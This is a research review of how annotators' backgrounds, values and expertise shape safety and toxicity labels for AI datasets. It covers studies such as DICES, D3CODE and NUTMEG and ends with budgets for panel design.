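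Black and White annotators differed widely on one conversation in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023). A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied enthusiastically that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. If those shares held in larger pools, a panel of five Black annotators would label the conversation unsafe by majority vote 84% of the time, and a panel of five White annotators 25% of the time. With so few people in each group, though, the 34-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 60 points. The researchers also chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is probably not typical.

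To look for patterns across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to about 101,000 verdicts from 252 annotators. In outline, the model is

verdict = conversation + annotator + ethnicity × (gender + age + education + round of data collection)

The conversation term accounts for some conversations being more dangerous than others. The annotator term accounts for some people being stricter than others, so one strict person who rated hundreds of conversations doesn't make a whole group look strict. The multiplication sign means the model estimates the effect of each trait and of its combinations with ethnicity. The model gives a 95% credible interval for each effect, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

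Ethnicity and gender each made little clear difference on their own once the other traits were held constant, but some combinations of the two mattered. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators of either gender to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Severity also affected the groups differently. Among Indigenous annotators, the estimated chance of an unsafe verdict rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of only 11 points among White annotators.

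Estimates for such narrow groups are very uncertain. Indigenous annotators with no education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to call content unsafe, but the dataset has only ten Indigenous annotators, and the credible interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference. Homan and colleagues also found a strong effect of age, but they describe older annotators as stricter in one passage and younger annotators as stricter in another. They acknowledge that adding combinations of traits left the model's predictive power roughly unchanged.

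Expertise made a larger difference than most of these traits did. In DICES-350, a safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. The experts were in-house staff who write the annotation guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter rule rather than noticed something the crowd missed. Either way, varying annotators' skills, as Cabitza's group advises, may affect labels as much as varying their origins.

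### Annotators in different countries

For the D3CODE dataset, Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 of 4,554 English comments for offensiveness, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Annotators in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the rest.

To test whether regions have their own norms, the researchers divided the agreement among people within a region by their agreement with people elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means that people agree more with others in their region than with people outside it. The ratio ranged from 1.00 for the region that includes China to 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, and was 1.31 for North America.

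Each ratio divides one very low number by another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with everyone else. Disagreement within each region was far greater than the difference between regions, partly because the researchers chose many comments likely to divide people. Grouping annotators by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values gave more mixed results. One of the six groups had a ratio of 1.46, while another had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with one another.

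Davani and colleagues also list comments that four regions labelled offensive and the other four did not. These examples are weak evidence of regional norms, since a region's label may depend on just three people. If people within every region were evenly divided on a comment, three-person panels from the eight regions would still split four to four 27% of the time. The pattern across many comments is more informative, and it shows that regions disagreed most on comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

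The sample also leaves out many people whom a global system would affect, because all the comments were in English and annotators had to report that they read and wrote it well. Even so, annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers dropped these answers from the rest of the analysis, which removed a larger share of the labels from some regions than from others.

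Recent international projects build on this work but don't measure how far safety labels differ between countries. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a multilingual safety benchmark in which three bilingual local annotators judge whether each response encourages harm or illegal acts in the legal and social context of their own country. The task uses local knowledge, but three annotators per response are too few to show how much people within a country disagree. The Malay- and Tamil-language annotators had median ages of 31.5 and 28, so older people's views may also be missing.

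Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied preferences instead of safety. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four replies, some of which reflected opposing values, such as secular and traditional ones. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle between opposing values, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. A panel with one member from each country could therefore seem diverse but miss views that are common in all five.

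Their study also shows that even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can't express a preference for values that none of the replies reflect. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked the model for four replies with diverse values.

### Small averages and larger gaps on a few items

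In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) designed their annotator pool to separate the effects of overlapping traits. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The annotators rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts used to generate them, and each image received about 32 ratings.

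If a woman and a man rated the same image, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 between Black and White annotators, and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest age bands. When annotators judged how harmful *other people* would find the image, the figures fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity. Part of the difference therefore seems to come from how the images affected the annotators personally. Instructions that ask for a personal reaction may bring out more variation than those that ask for a general judgement.

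Small average gaps between groups can still change the labels on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and counted the images that one group's panel would usually label unsafe while a panel of everyone else would label them safe. For each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups, this happened with 24 to 28 of the 450 images that concerned bias or stereotypes, or about 6%. The simulation probably overstates how repeatable these results are, because each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per image, so every draw of five reused nearly the same people.

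In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) also found that the influence of background depends on the content. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity had no significant effect alone, but it slightly increased the weight that annotators gave to harm to children. Together, traits accounted for only a small part of the variation in ratings. These effects are also less certain than they look, because the analysis included a separate baseline for each prompt but not for each annotator. With 15,000 ratings from only 100 people, a few unusually strict individuals can make a trait they happen to share look important.

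*Who and What?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings. No annotator trait had a reliable effect on its own, but hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. These findings suggest that organisers should consider the content when choosing annotators' backgrounds.

### Tracing divided votes to groups

Comparing groups' average ratings can miss disagreement between them. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the two groups have the same average over both comments. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos developed a method that checks, for each comment separately, whether differences between groups explain how its votes divide.

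They begin with polarization, which they measure from the shape of the votes. Let f(i) be the share of annotators who chose point i on a scale, and m the most popular point. Moving away from m, the shares normally fall. If they rise again, there is a second cluster of opinion, and

polarization = the largest rise from one point to the next, moving away from m, divided by f(m)

The score is 0 if the shares never rise. If ten people rate a comment, and the ratings from 1 to 5 receive, in order, four, one, zero, three and two votes, the largest rise is from zero votes to three. The peak has four votes, so polarization is 3/4, or 0.75.

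A group may explain this division if its members agree among themselves. In an invented example from the paper, polarization is 0.62 among all annotators but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so much of the division lies between the two. Small groups can look united or divided by chance, however. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore split each comment's annotators at random 100 times, into groups of the same sizes as the real ones. They average the results over all comments with some polarization and calculate

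attribution = (G − R) / (1 − R)

where G is the average polarization within the real group and R is the average within the random groups. A score of 0 means that the group is no different from a random one. The sign is harder to interpret. By this formula, a group whose members agree with one another gets a negative score, but the paper describes positive scores as the sign of a disagreement with other groups. The table therefore gives only the sizes of the statistically significant scores, which can't exceed 1.

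| Dataset | Annotators per item | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity comments | About 5 | Black 0.21 | None |
| Hate speech posts (Sap and others) | 5–6 | None | Women 0.24, men 0.09 |
| DICES-350 | 123 | Asian 0.07, Black 0.04 | None |
| DICES-990 | About 73 | Latino 0.13, White 0.12, Black 0.09, other 0.08 | Men 0.03, women 0.02 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarization. The table supports this better for ethnicity, which was significant in three datasets, than for gender, which was significant in two. The effects in the DICES data are small, although these datasets have by far the most annotators per item. The highest score in the study, 0.53 for transgender annotators in the Stanford data, comes from only 31 labels. The significance levels are approximate because the researchers used a faster test in place of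 one that makes fewer assumptions.

For some traits with a natural order, the scores changed steadily along the scale. In the Stanford data, for example, they shifted steadily from people who said religion was unimportant to them to those who said it was very important. A steady trend across several groups is harder to attribute to chance than one high score.

The researchers also looked for polarization that no group could explain. For each comment, they searched for a set of annotators with no polarization, whatever its members had in common. In the two datasets with small panels, they checked every set of three or more annotators. The DICES panels contain too many sets to check, so the researchers tried 1,000 random groupings of each comment's annotators. They found a set with no polarization for every DICES comment but not for every comment in the other two datasets. They suggest that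 small panels may lack members of the group that would explain the division.

There is a simpler, arithmetic explanation. If five people choose 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, no three of them form a single cluster, and the lowest score any set can reach is 0.5. Among eleven people on the same scale, at least three must choose the same point, and those three have a score of zero. The DICES question had only three options, so any five people include a set that scores zero. This "inherent polarization" therefore reflects the limits of small panels more than a kind of disagreement that backgrounds can't explain.

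Their estimate that 20 annotators per item are enough comes from repeated sampling. For each panel size, they drew 30 random panels and measured how much the polarization within groups varied between draws. The variation fell quickly at first but only slightly beyond 20 annotators, and some remained at every size. Only the DICES datasets had enough annotators to test this, and most of their conversations showed little polarization. The estimate also applies to averages over a whole dataset, since the method can't identify the source of the division on a single comment. A random panel of 20 from the DICES-350 pool would include only about five Black annotators, too few to establish what Black annotators think of one conversation.

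### Opinion or carelessness

Carelessness, such as rushing or misreading the instructions, doesn't explain the differences between groups well. It should affect every kind of content, but in these studies the differences tended to be larger on comments about identity and on images that concerned bias. Still, Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

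In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens offer a statistical method for this. Older methods assume that each item has one correct label, so they treat an annotator who often departs from the consensus as unreliable. NUTMEG assumes one correct label per item *for each group*. It models every label in two steps:

1. With probability θ, the annotator pays attention and gives their own group's label.
2. Otherwise, the annotator answers from a personal habit, such as guessing or always choosing the same option.

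An annotator with a θ of 0.9 who otherwise guesses between two labels would give the group's label 95% of the time. The method searches for the group labels and θ values that best explain all the data. Someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group still gets a high θ, while someone who agrees with neither gets a low one.

The researchers tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 150 annotators, a minority of 20%, and five labels for each of 500 items. Its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a method that assumes a single correct label. When the researchers varied the size of the minority, five labels per item were enough to recover the opinion of a 30% minority with 92% accuracy, but fifteen were not enough to reach that accuracy for a 10% minority. NUTMEG also overestimated group disagreement when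 there was very little, so it can count some careless labels as differences of opinion.

The simulated annotators behaved exactly as the method assumes, so the test favoured it. On real politeness ratings from POPQUORN, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's ratings better than models trained on majority labels or on all the individual ratings. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, there was no significant difference, which fits the finding in *Who and What?* that no trait alone reliably affected those ratings.

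NUTMEG can't identify a mistake that a whole group shares. If most members of one group misread "threat" to include any angry language, the method will treat their reading as the group's opinion. Asking annotators for their reasons would help distinguish a shared mistake from a real disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues collected 5,372 written comments with the ratings, which can show whether annotators objected to an image or misunderstood the question.

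### Filters that remove minority views

Before analysing the DICES data, Homan and colleagues flagged people who took an unusually short or long time, repeatedly gave the same answer, or disagreed with others unusually often. They then inspected each person's answers by hand and excluded 31 people.

The disagreement rule can remove the people a varied pool is meant to include. Suppose that careful annotators give their own group's label 95% of the time, and that a minority sees 30% of items differently from the majority. A careful member of the minority will match the majority label on only 68% of items. A member of the majority who tosses a coin on 60% of items and labels the rest carefully will also match on 68%. A rule that removes everyone below 75% would remove both.

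Comparing each annotator with others in their own group avoids the problem, but only if the pool has enough members of each group. Another option is to test attention with items that no group is likely to dispute. Davani and colleagues included five clearly inoffensive comments among each person's 40 and removed anyone who got one wrong. This is less likely to exclude people for holding minority views, but it also removes careful people who make a single mistake. If careful people get 3% of such questions wrong, the rule removes 14% of them.

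Organisers can also release the labels of the people they removed, as Aroyo and colleagues did. According to their tables, the filter removed 6 of 29 Black annotators and 5 of 30 White annotators from the DICES-350 pool, so it did not clearly affect one group more than the other. But it removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women, leaving 47 men and 57 women. These counts can't show whether the men were less careful or disagreed more, but other researchers can check because the dataset also records how long each person spent on every conversation.

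## Predicting labels from demographics: how much background explains

Most attempts to predict an annotator's labels from their age, gender, ethnicity and education have had little success. These results are compatible with the measured differences between groups, because two groups can differ clearly on average even when knowing a person's group barely helps predict their labels.

### Why averages say little about individuals

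Suppose 70% of one group and 55% of another would call the comment about voting toxic, and the pool contains equal numbers of both. With 200 people from each group, the gap would easily pass a significance test. But "toxic" is the best guess for both groups, so knowing which group each person belongs to doesn't raise the overall accuracy above 62.5%.

Comparing variances shows how little the group explains. If "toxic" counts as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is s(1 − s), where s is the share who chose "toxic".

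- Within the groups, the variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210 and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248, or 0.229 on average.
- Between the groups, it is 0.075² = 0.006, because each group's share lies 0.075 from the pool's share of 0.625.

The two parts add up to about 0.234, so group membership accounts for 2.4% of the variance. The rest is disagreement among people in the same group.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a group's average behaviour explains what its members do. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give the example that white annotators may on average be more likely to label African American Vernacular English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

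### How much variation traits explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well annotators' recorded traits predict their labels in ten sets of labels for toxicity, politeness, irony and similar judgements. In a regression that let each text have its own average label, traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. For comparison, traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

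These percentages slightly understate the role of background, because the total variation includes differences between texts, such as how rude a comment is, which no annotator trait could explain. Without those differences, the traits account for roughly 1% to 15% of the remaining variation. Hu and Collier call their regression a weak baseline because it assumes linear effects and ignores combinations of traits. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a separate analysis of eight datasets, which also found that traits such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation.

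In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) concluded that organisers should recruit demographically balanced pools. The politeness and offensiveness ratings mentioned earlier come from their dataset, POPQUORN, for which they recruited people who matched the US population in sex, age and race. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators rated the same comments an average of 0.29 points higher than White annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

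The POPQUORN regression allowed for differences between comments but not between individual annotators, so a few unusually strict people could make a trait look important, as in *PluriHarms*. *Who and What?* gave each annotator a separate baseline, which may be why it found no reliable effect of any trait alone in the same data. Hu and Collier found that adding such baselines hardly changed the estimated effect sizes. The average gaps in POPQUORN may therefore be real, but the 262 people who rated offensiveness are too few to establish them.

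Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' scores in an earlier dataset. White annotators' averages correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. They took this as a sign that the original annotators were mostly White. However, the gap may reflect only the number of ratings in each average. Each comment had about nine new ratings, and most would have come from White annotators. If six people from one group and one from another rated each comment, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts correlations of 0.66 and 0.42 even when the groups have identical views.

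### Gender across four tasks

In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester, Sharma and colleagues looked for gender differences in tasks that have little to do with identity. Annotators had rated the emotions in headlines, the similarity of word pairs and the sentiment of short texts, and had judged whether a writer believed a statement. The researchers compared men's and women's ratings, then randomly reassigned the annotators to the two groups up to 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a larger difference.

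Only one of eleven comparisons, for sentiment, was significant (p = 0.021). Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while women more often chose "neutral" or one of the extremes. Even this result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose which ratings to compare after seeing charts of the data.

Some of the other results are only weak evidence that men and women label alike. Seven of the eleven comparisons used the headlines, which only three men and three women had rated. Six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the largest possible gap would arise by chance one time in ten. The word-similarity data had far more annotators, 196 men and 157 women, and included word pairs chosen to reflect associations typical of men or of women. The p-value for similarity was 0.053, just above the usual threshold.

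In a second test, Biester and colleagues measured how closely each annotator agreed with the combined ratings of other people of the same gender, of the other gender, and of everyone. Annotators did not agree significantly more with their own gender than with the other. On the three tasks with many annotators, they tended to agree most with everyone's combined ratings, probably because averaging more ratings reduces random error. For these tasks, the number of annotators mattered more than their gender.

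Biester and colleagues warn against extending the result to hate speech, where an annotator may belong to the group under attack, or to traits such as race and nationality.

### Models that know who is labelling

A regression may miss patterns that a language model could learn, such as a group's reaction to particular words. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested this on the Stanford toxicity data, using 111,780 labels from 5,002 annotators. They trained three kinds of model to predict each person's labels on new comments:

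1. The baseline model had a shared part that read the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from about 22 labels.
2. The group model added a layer shared by all annotators with the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation.
3. The control model had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled the annotators among the groups.

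The control shows whether any improvement comes from the traits or just from a larger model. The table gives F1 averaged over the two labels, where 100 is perfect.

| Annotators | Baseline | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

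None of the differences between models was significant for any group. But all three models had already seen each annotator's earlier labels, so the experiment shows only that knowing someone's group adds little once those labels are known. It doesn't show that the group is uninformative. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can help as a starting estimate when nothing else is known about a person.

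Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested that situation in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on four versions of the input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an identification number for the annotator; and the text with both.

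When the models predicted known annotators' labels on new texts, adding traits improved the predictions somewhat. Adding identification numbers improved them much more, and adding traits as well made no further difference. When the models predicted the labels of annotators who were not in the training data, traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. This suggests that the models had not learned how groups judge texts, because that knowledge should have carried over to new members of the same groups.

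The researchers then compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with annotators who shared a common combination, to see what the models had learned from the traits. The gains were large for the unique profiles, but neither consistent nor substantial for the common ones. The models had used rare profiles to identify individual annotators and had learned how each of them labelled.

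Earlier results do not all agree. In a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, annotators' traits improved predictions, but their identification numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets or the design of the models may explain the conflict, which remains unresolved.

These results also weaken the case for saving money by having a language model stand in for missing annotators. Hu and Collier gave six models, including GPT-4, the traits of real annotators and asked the models to predict those people's labels. On data about irony, traits explained 9% of the variance in the regression, but adding them to the prompt raised the share the models explained by only about one percentage point on average. Newer models may use the traits better, but they can't recover differences that the traits don't reflect.

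### Grouping annotators by how they label

If an annotator's record predicts more than their background does, organisers could form groups from the records. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this for sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, most of them African. Their method needs no personal information:

1. For each pair of annotators, it measures agreement on the items that both labelled, using kappa for tasks with one label per item.
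2. A standard clustering algorithm puts annotators who agree with one another into the same group. The number of groups is usually three, to match the smallest number of labels on any item.
3. Each group's majority label becomes a separate target for training.
4. The model predicts every group's label for a new item, and the most common prediction becomes the final answer.

Eleven annotators of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin formed two groups of three and one of five. Of the study's 40 datasets, 25 had as many labels per item as annotators, or nearly as many. The researchers did not cluster the annotators in those datasets, so the evidence for clustering comes from the other 15.

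On those 15 datasets, a model with a shared text reader and one output per group had an average F1 of 64. The same design with one output per annotator averaged 57, and a model trained on majority labels averaged 53. The grouped model beat the majority-label model on every dataset. Belay and colleagues attribute part of the grouped model's advantage over the per-annotator model to uneven workloads. One Pidgin annotator labelled 7,982 tweets and another only 676, too few for the model to learn that person's habits well.

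The gain over majority voting is probably smaller than these averages suggest. On three datasets, the majority-label model scored almost the same as it would have by always giving the most common label. For example, 55% of the Pidgin labels were "negative", so answering "negative" every time would score 23.7. The model scored 23.5, so it had apparently learned nothing. Without those three datasets, the average gain falls from 11 points to 6.

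Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label, so their results show that keeping groups separate during training can help a model predict that label, but not that it represents minority views better. The final vote between groups can still discard those views. Clusters based on agreement may reflect how strict or careless annotators are, as well as their values, and no clustering method can find an opinion that nobody in the pool holds.

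### Three psychiatrists with three standards

People with the same profession can disagree as persistently as people from different backgrounds. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists discussed the scales and practised together for 90 minutes, then worked alone, rating each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

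The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Disagreement was generally greatest where a bad response could do the most harm. The table shows how far ratings typically were from the three psychiatrists' average, in points on the five-point scale.

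| Risk in the response | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.60 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.60 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.57 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.50 |
| Supporting substance use | 0.48 |
| Punishing ADHD-related behaviour | 0.46 |

The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was significant but modest, at 0.14 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26). Disagreement varied less regularly with severity. The psychiatrists disagreed most about severe cases, and slightly more about mild cases than moderate ones.

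Interviews after the ratings linked much of the disagreement to different ideas of good care. One psychiatrist asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings overall. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third emphasised cultural context and gave the lowest ratings.

Their standards differed most on whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. The third psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and gave 92% of the responses a 2. The first was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that the first psychiatrist rated 4 on this quality, the third rated 163 as 2, and averaging those ratings would give a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

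With one psychiatrist for each approach, the study can't separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit of strictness. The interviews also took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have been giving reasons for habits they already had. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and say that other panels need to repeat it. The result does show that a shared profession, shared instructions and a joint practice session do not guarantee a shared standard. Recruiting more psychiatrists would give a more precise average, but that average would still depend on how many of them held each view.

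### Varying values, expertise and experience

These findings suggest looking beyond demographics when choosing annotators. Across four datasets of harmful language, *Who and What?* found that annotators' attitudes played a strong role, although the patterns varied considerably between datasets. It also describes a 2022 study by Sap and others in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated African American English as more toxic. In a dataset containing both kinds of text, those differences would partly cancel out.

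Attitudes do not always predict labels better than demographics do. In Hu and Collier's comparison, annotators' backgrounds explained the most variation in labels (10.6%) in a toxicity dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. But the share was only 4.5% in another toxicity dataset that included attitudes, and 9.7% in a dataset on social norms that recorded only demographics. Davani and colleagues also found mixed results when they grouped annotators by moral values.

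Expertise has a clearer role when an item has a right answer. In POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher on F1 than people with only a high-school education, with other traits held constant. A wider mix of skills therefore doesn't always help, because it can add people who make more mistakes. But where experts follow different schools of thought, organisers need people from more than one. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they start and storing that declaration with each rating. Users of the data could then see which standard a label reflects.

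Someone who thinks hate speech is a serious problem will probably label more comments as hateful, but asking annotators about that attitude is close to asking the labelling question itself. Organisers who select annotators by their values can therefore largely choose the result by deciding how many of each kind to recruit. They can match a pool to a census by age or gender, but there is no census of clinical philosophies or of attitudes to online insults. They would have to decide on those proportions themselves or run a survey first.

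### Why weak prediction does not settle the question

Defenders of varied pools can reply that organisers need to know whether a different pool would produce different labels, not what each person would choose. A trait that hardly predicts one person's vote can still change a panel's. In the opening example, knowing an annotator's group did not improve any of the guesses, but a panel of fifteen from the first group would label the comment toxic 95% of the time, compared with 65% for a panel of fifteen from the second.

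A small average can also hide a large effect on a few items. For example, 2% of comments might contain an insult that 80% of its targets call toxic, compared with 20% of everyone else, while the two groups judge all other comments alike. If each group makes up half the pool, the average gap is 1.2 percentage points. In a regression like Hu and Collier's, which gives each trait one effect across all texts, group membership would explain less than 0.1% of the variance, even though it explains 36% on the insulting comments alone.

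Such an effect would also be hard to see in the tests with language models, because a model that learned the pattern perfectly would raise its accuracy from 50% to 80% on the insulting comments but by only 0.6 percentage points overall. Even so, the filter's mistakes would affect the same people every time. Five annotators from outside the targeted group would label such a comment toxic 6% of the time, while five from inside it would do so 94% of the time.

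The example uses invented numbers, but real findings are consistent with it. Researchers have found larger gaps on comments about identity and images about bias, and older annotators react more strongly to hateful words. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues expected group information to help more on comments that refer to the groups in the model, but they did not test this. Scoring predictions separately on those comments would be the most useful check.

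The evidence supports including several people from each group the content concerns, because one person can't represent a whole group. If 70% of a group's members find a comment toxic, a single member will disagree with that majority 30% of the time, but most of a panel of five members will disagree with it only 16% of the time. The fairness argument for including them, that people should have a say in the rules meant to protect them, doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict their labels.

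The evidence does not suggest that a demographically varied pool will change the labels on every task. Balancing men and women will probably make little difference when annotators judge word similarity or the sentiment of ordinary text. Variety in age, gender and ethnicity also does not ensure variety in values or professional judgement, so organisers have to ask about those separately.

Organisers can check for these effects only if they record annotators' backgrounds and keep the individual labels, as Biester and colleagues recommend. They also have to protect annotators' privacy. In *Beyond Demographics*, four ordinary traits were enough to single out some annotators, so publishing full profiles beside every label could reveal who they are.

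## Designing panels within a budget

Organisers who want more annotators per comment, and more of them from the groups a comment concerns, have to label fewer comments or find more money. The trade-offs are easiest to follow when the budget is fixed.

### What 15,000 judgements buy

Suppose the organisers of a toxicity dataset can afford 15,000 judgements. They could collect 3 labels for each of 5,000 comments, 15 for each of 1,000, or 100 for each of 150. If annotators come at random from the pool, the designs compare as follows:

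| | 5,000 × 3 | 1,000 × 15 | 150 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for a filter that is 80% accurate | ±1.1 points | ±2.5 points | ±6.4 points |
| Chance that the majority matches the pool on a 60:40 comment | 65% | 79% | 98% |
| Standard error of the recorded share on a 70:30 comment | 26 points | 12 points | 5 points |
| Comments containing something found in 1% of all comments | 50 | 10 | 1 or 2 |
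| Average number of panel members from a group that makes up 13% of the pool | 0.4 | 2 | 13 |

The margins in the top row reflect only the luck of which comments are in the test, not mistakes in the labels.

Of these designs, three annotators per comment covers the widest range of comments and is the best for training a filter or comparing two filters by accuracy, although Dorner and Hardt's proof implies that one label on each of 15,000 comments would be better. It reveals little about any single comment. When the pool is split 60:40 on a comment, three annotators all agree 28% of the time, so many contested comments look settled.

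Fifteen annotators per comment give a reliable majority label when the pool splits 70:30 or more clearly. They can't show what a small group thinks of one comment, because only about two members of that group will see it. A hundred annotators per comment can show this roughly, but the budget then covers only 150 comments, which can miss rare kinds of content. If one comment in a hundred contains a slur from a regional dialect, the dataset has a 22% chance of including none.

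All three designs cost about the same. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* sets out the charges of a platform that recruits paid participants for research. Researchers must pay at least $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least $12. It adds a fee of a third for universities and non-profits, or about 43% for companies. Annotators for *CEI* (2026), a test of whether language models understand implied meaning, took a median of about one minute per item. At that speed, 15,000 judgements take 250 hours:

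| Hourly pay | Annotators receive | Total for a university | Total for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $2,000 | $2,667 | $2,857 |
| $12 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $4,286 |
| $16 | $4,000 | $5,333 | $5,714 |

Paying the lowest rate may not be worth the savings. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo which found that low pay attracts a narrower range of participants. They suggest paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for 30-minute studies.

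The time per item matters as much as the hourly rate. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) paid students €18.30 an hour and expected them to spend four minutes on each document in the main task. At that pace, 15,000 judgements would cost €18,300. Specialists cost far more. Lawyers recruited by a data company for *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, so even 250 hours of their time would cost $25,000 to $37,500 before fees.

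Each additional person also needs time to read the instructions and get started. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) measured a median of 7.9 minutes per session spent on tasks other than labelling. If 300 people label 50 comments each, that adds about 40 hours, or $632 for a university paying $12 an hour. When the researchers first asked people about their relevant life experience, the median rose to 18.6 minutes, which would raise the added cost to $1,488. The questions changed the labels and increased disagreement, so organisers who want varied perspectives may find them worth the money.

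Pricing used to discourage large panels. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, the marketplace added a 20% fee to workers' pay, and another 20% if ten or more people did the same task. Each label therefore cost about 17% more from a panel of fifteen than from a panel of nine. Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026, and Prolific's fee does not depend on panel size.

### From a varied pool to varied panels

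Suppose a group makes up 13% of the pool, roughly the share of Black Americans in the US population. The chance that a random panel of K annotators includes nobody from the group is 0.87^K. This chance is 50% for a panel of five, 19% for twelve and 12% for fifteen.

Even when a panel includes members of the group, other annotators nearly always outnumber them. The group has a majority on about 2% of panels of five, and on fewer than one in 3,000 panels of twelve or fifteen. Suppose every member of the group finds a comment toxic, but only 20% of other people do. A panel of five will label it toxic 17% of the time, and a panel of fifteen only 5%. Under majority voting, a larger panel is more likely to include someone from the group but less likely to choose the group's label.

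Recruiting a representative sample, which Prolific offers at no extra charge, balances the pool as a whole, but the annotators who see each comment are still assigned at random and may not be a balanced group.

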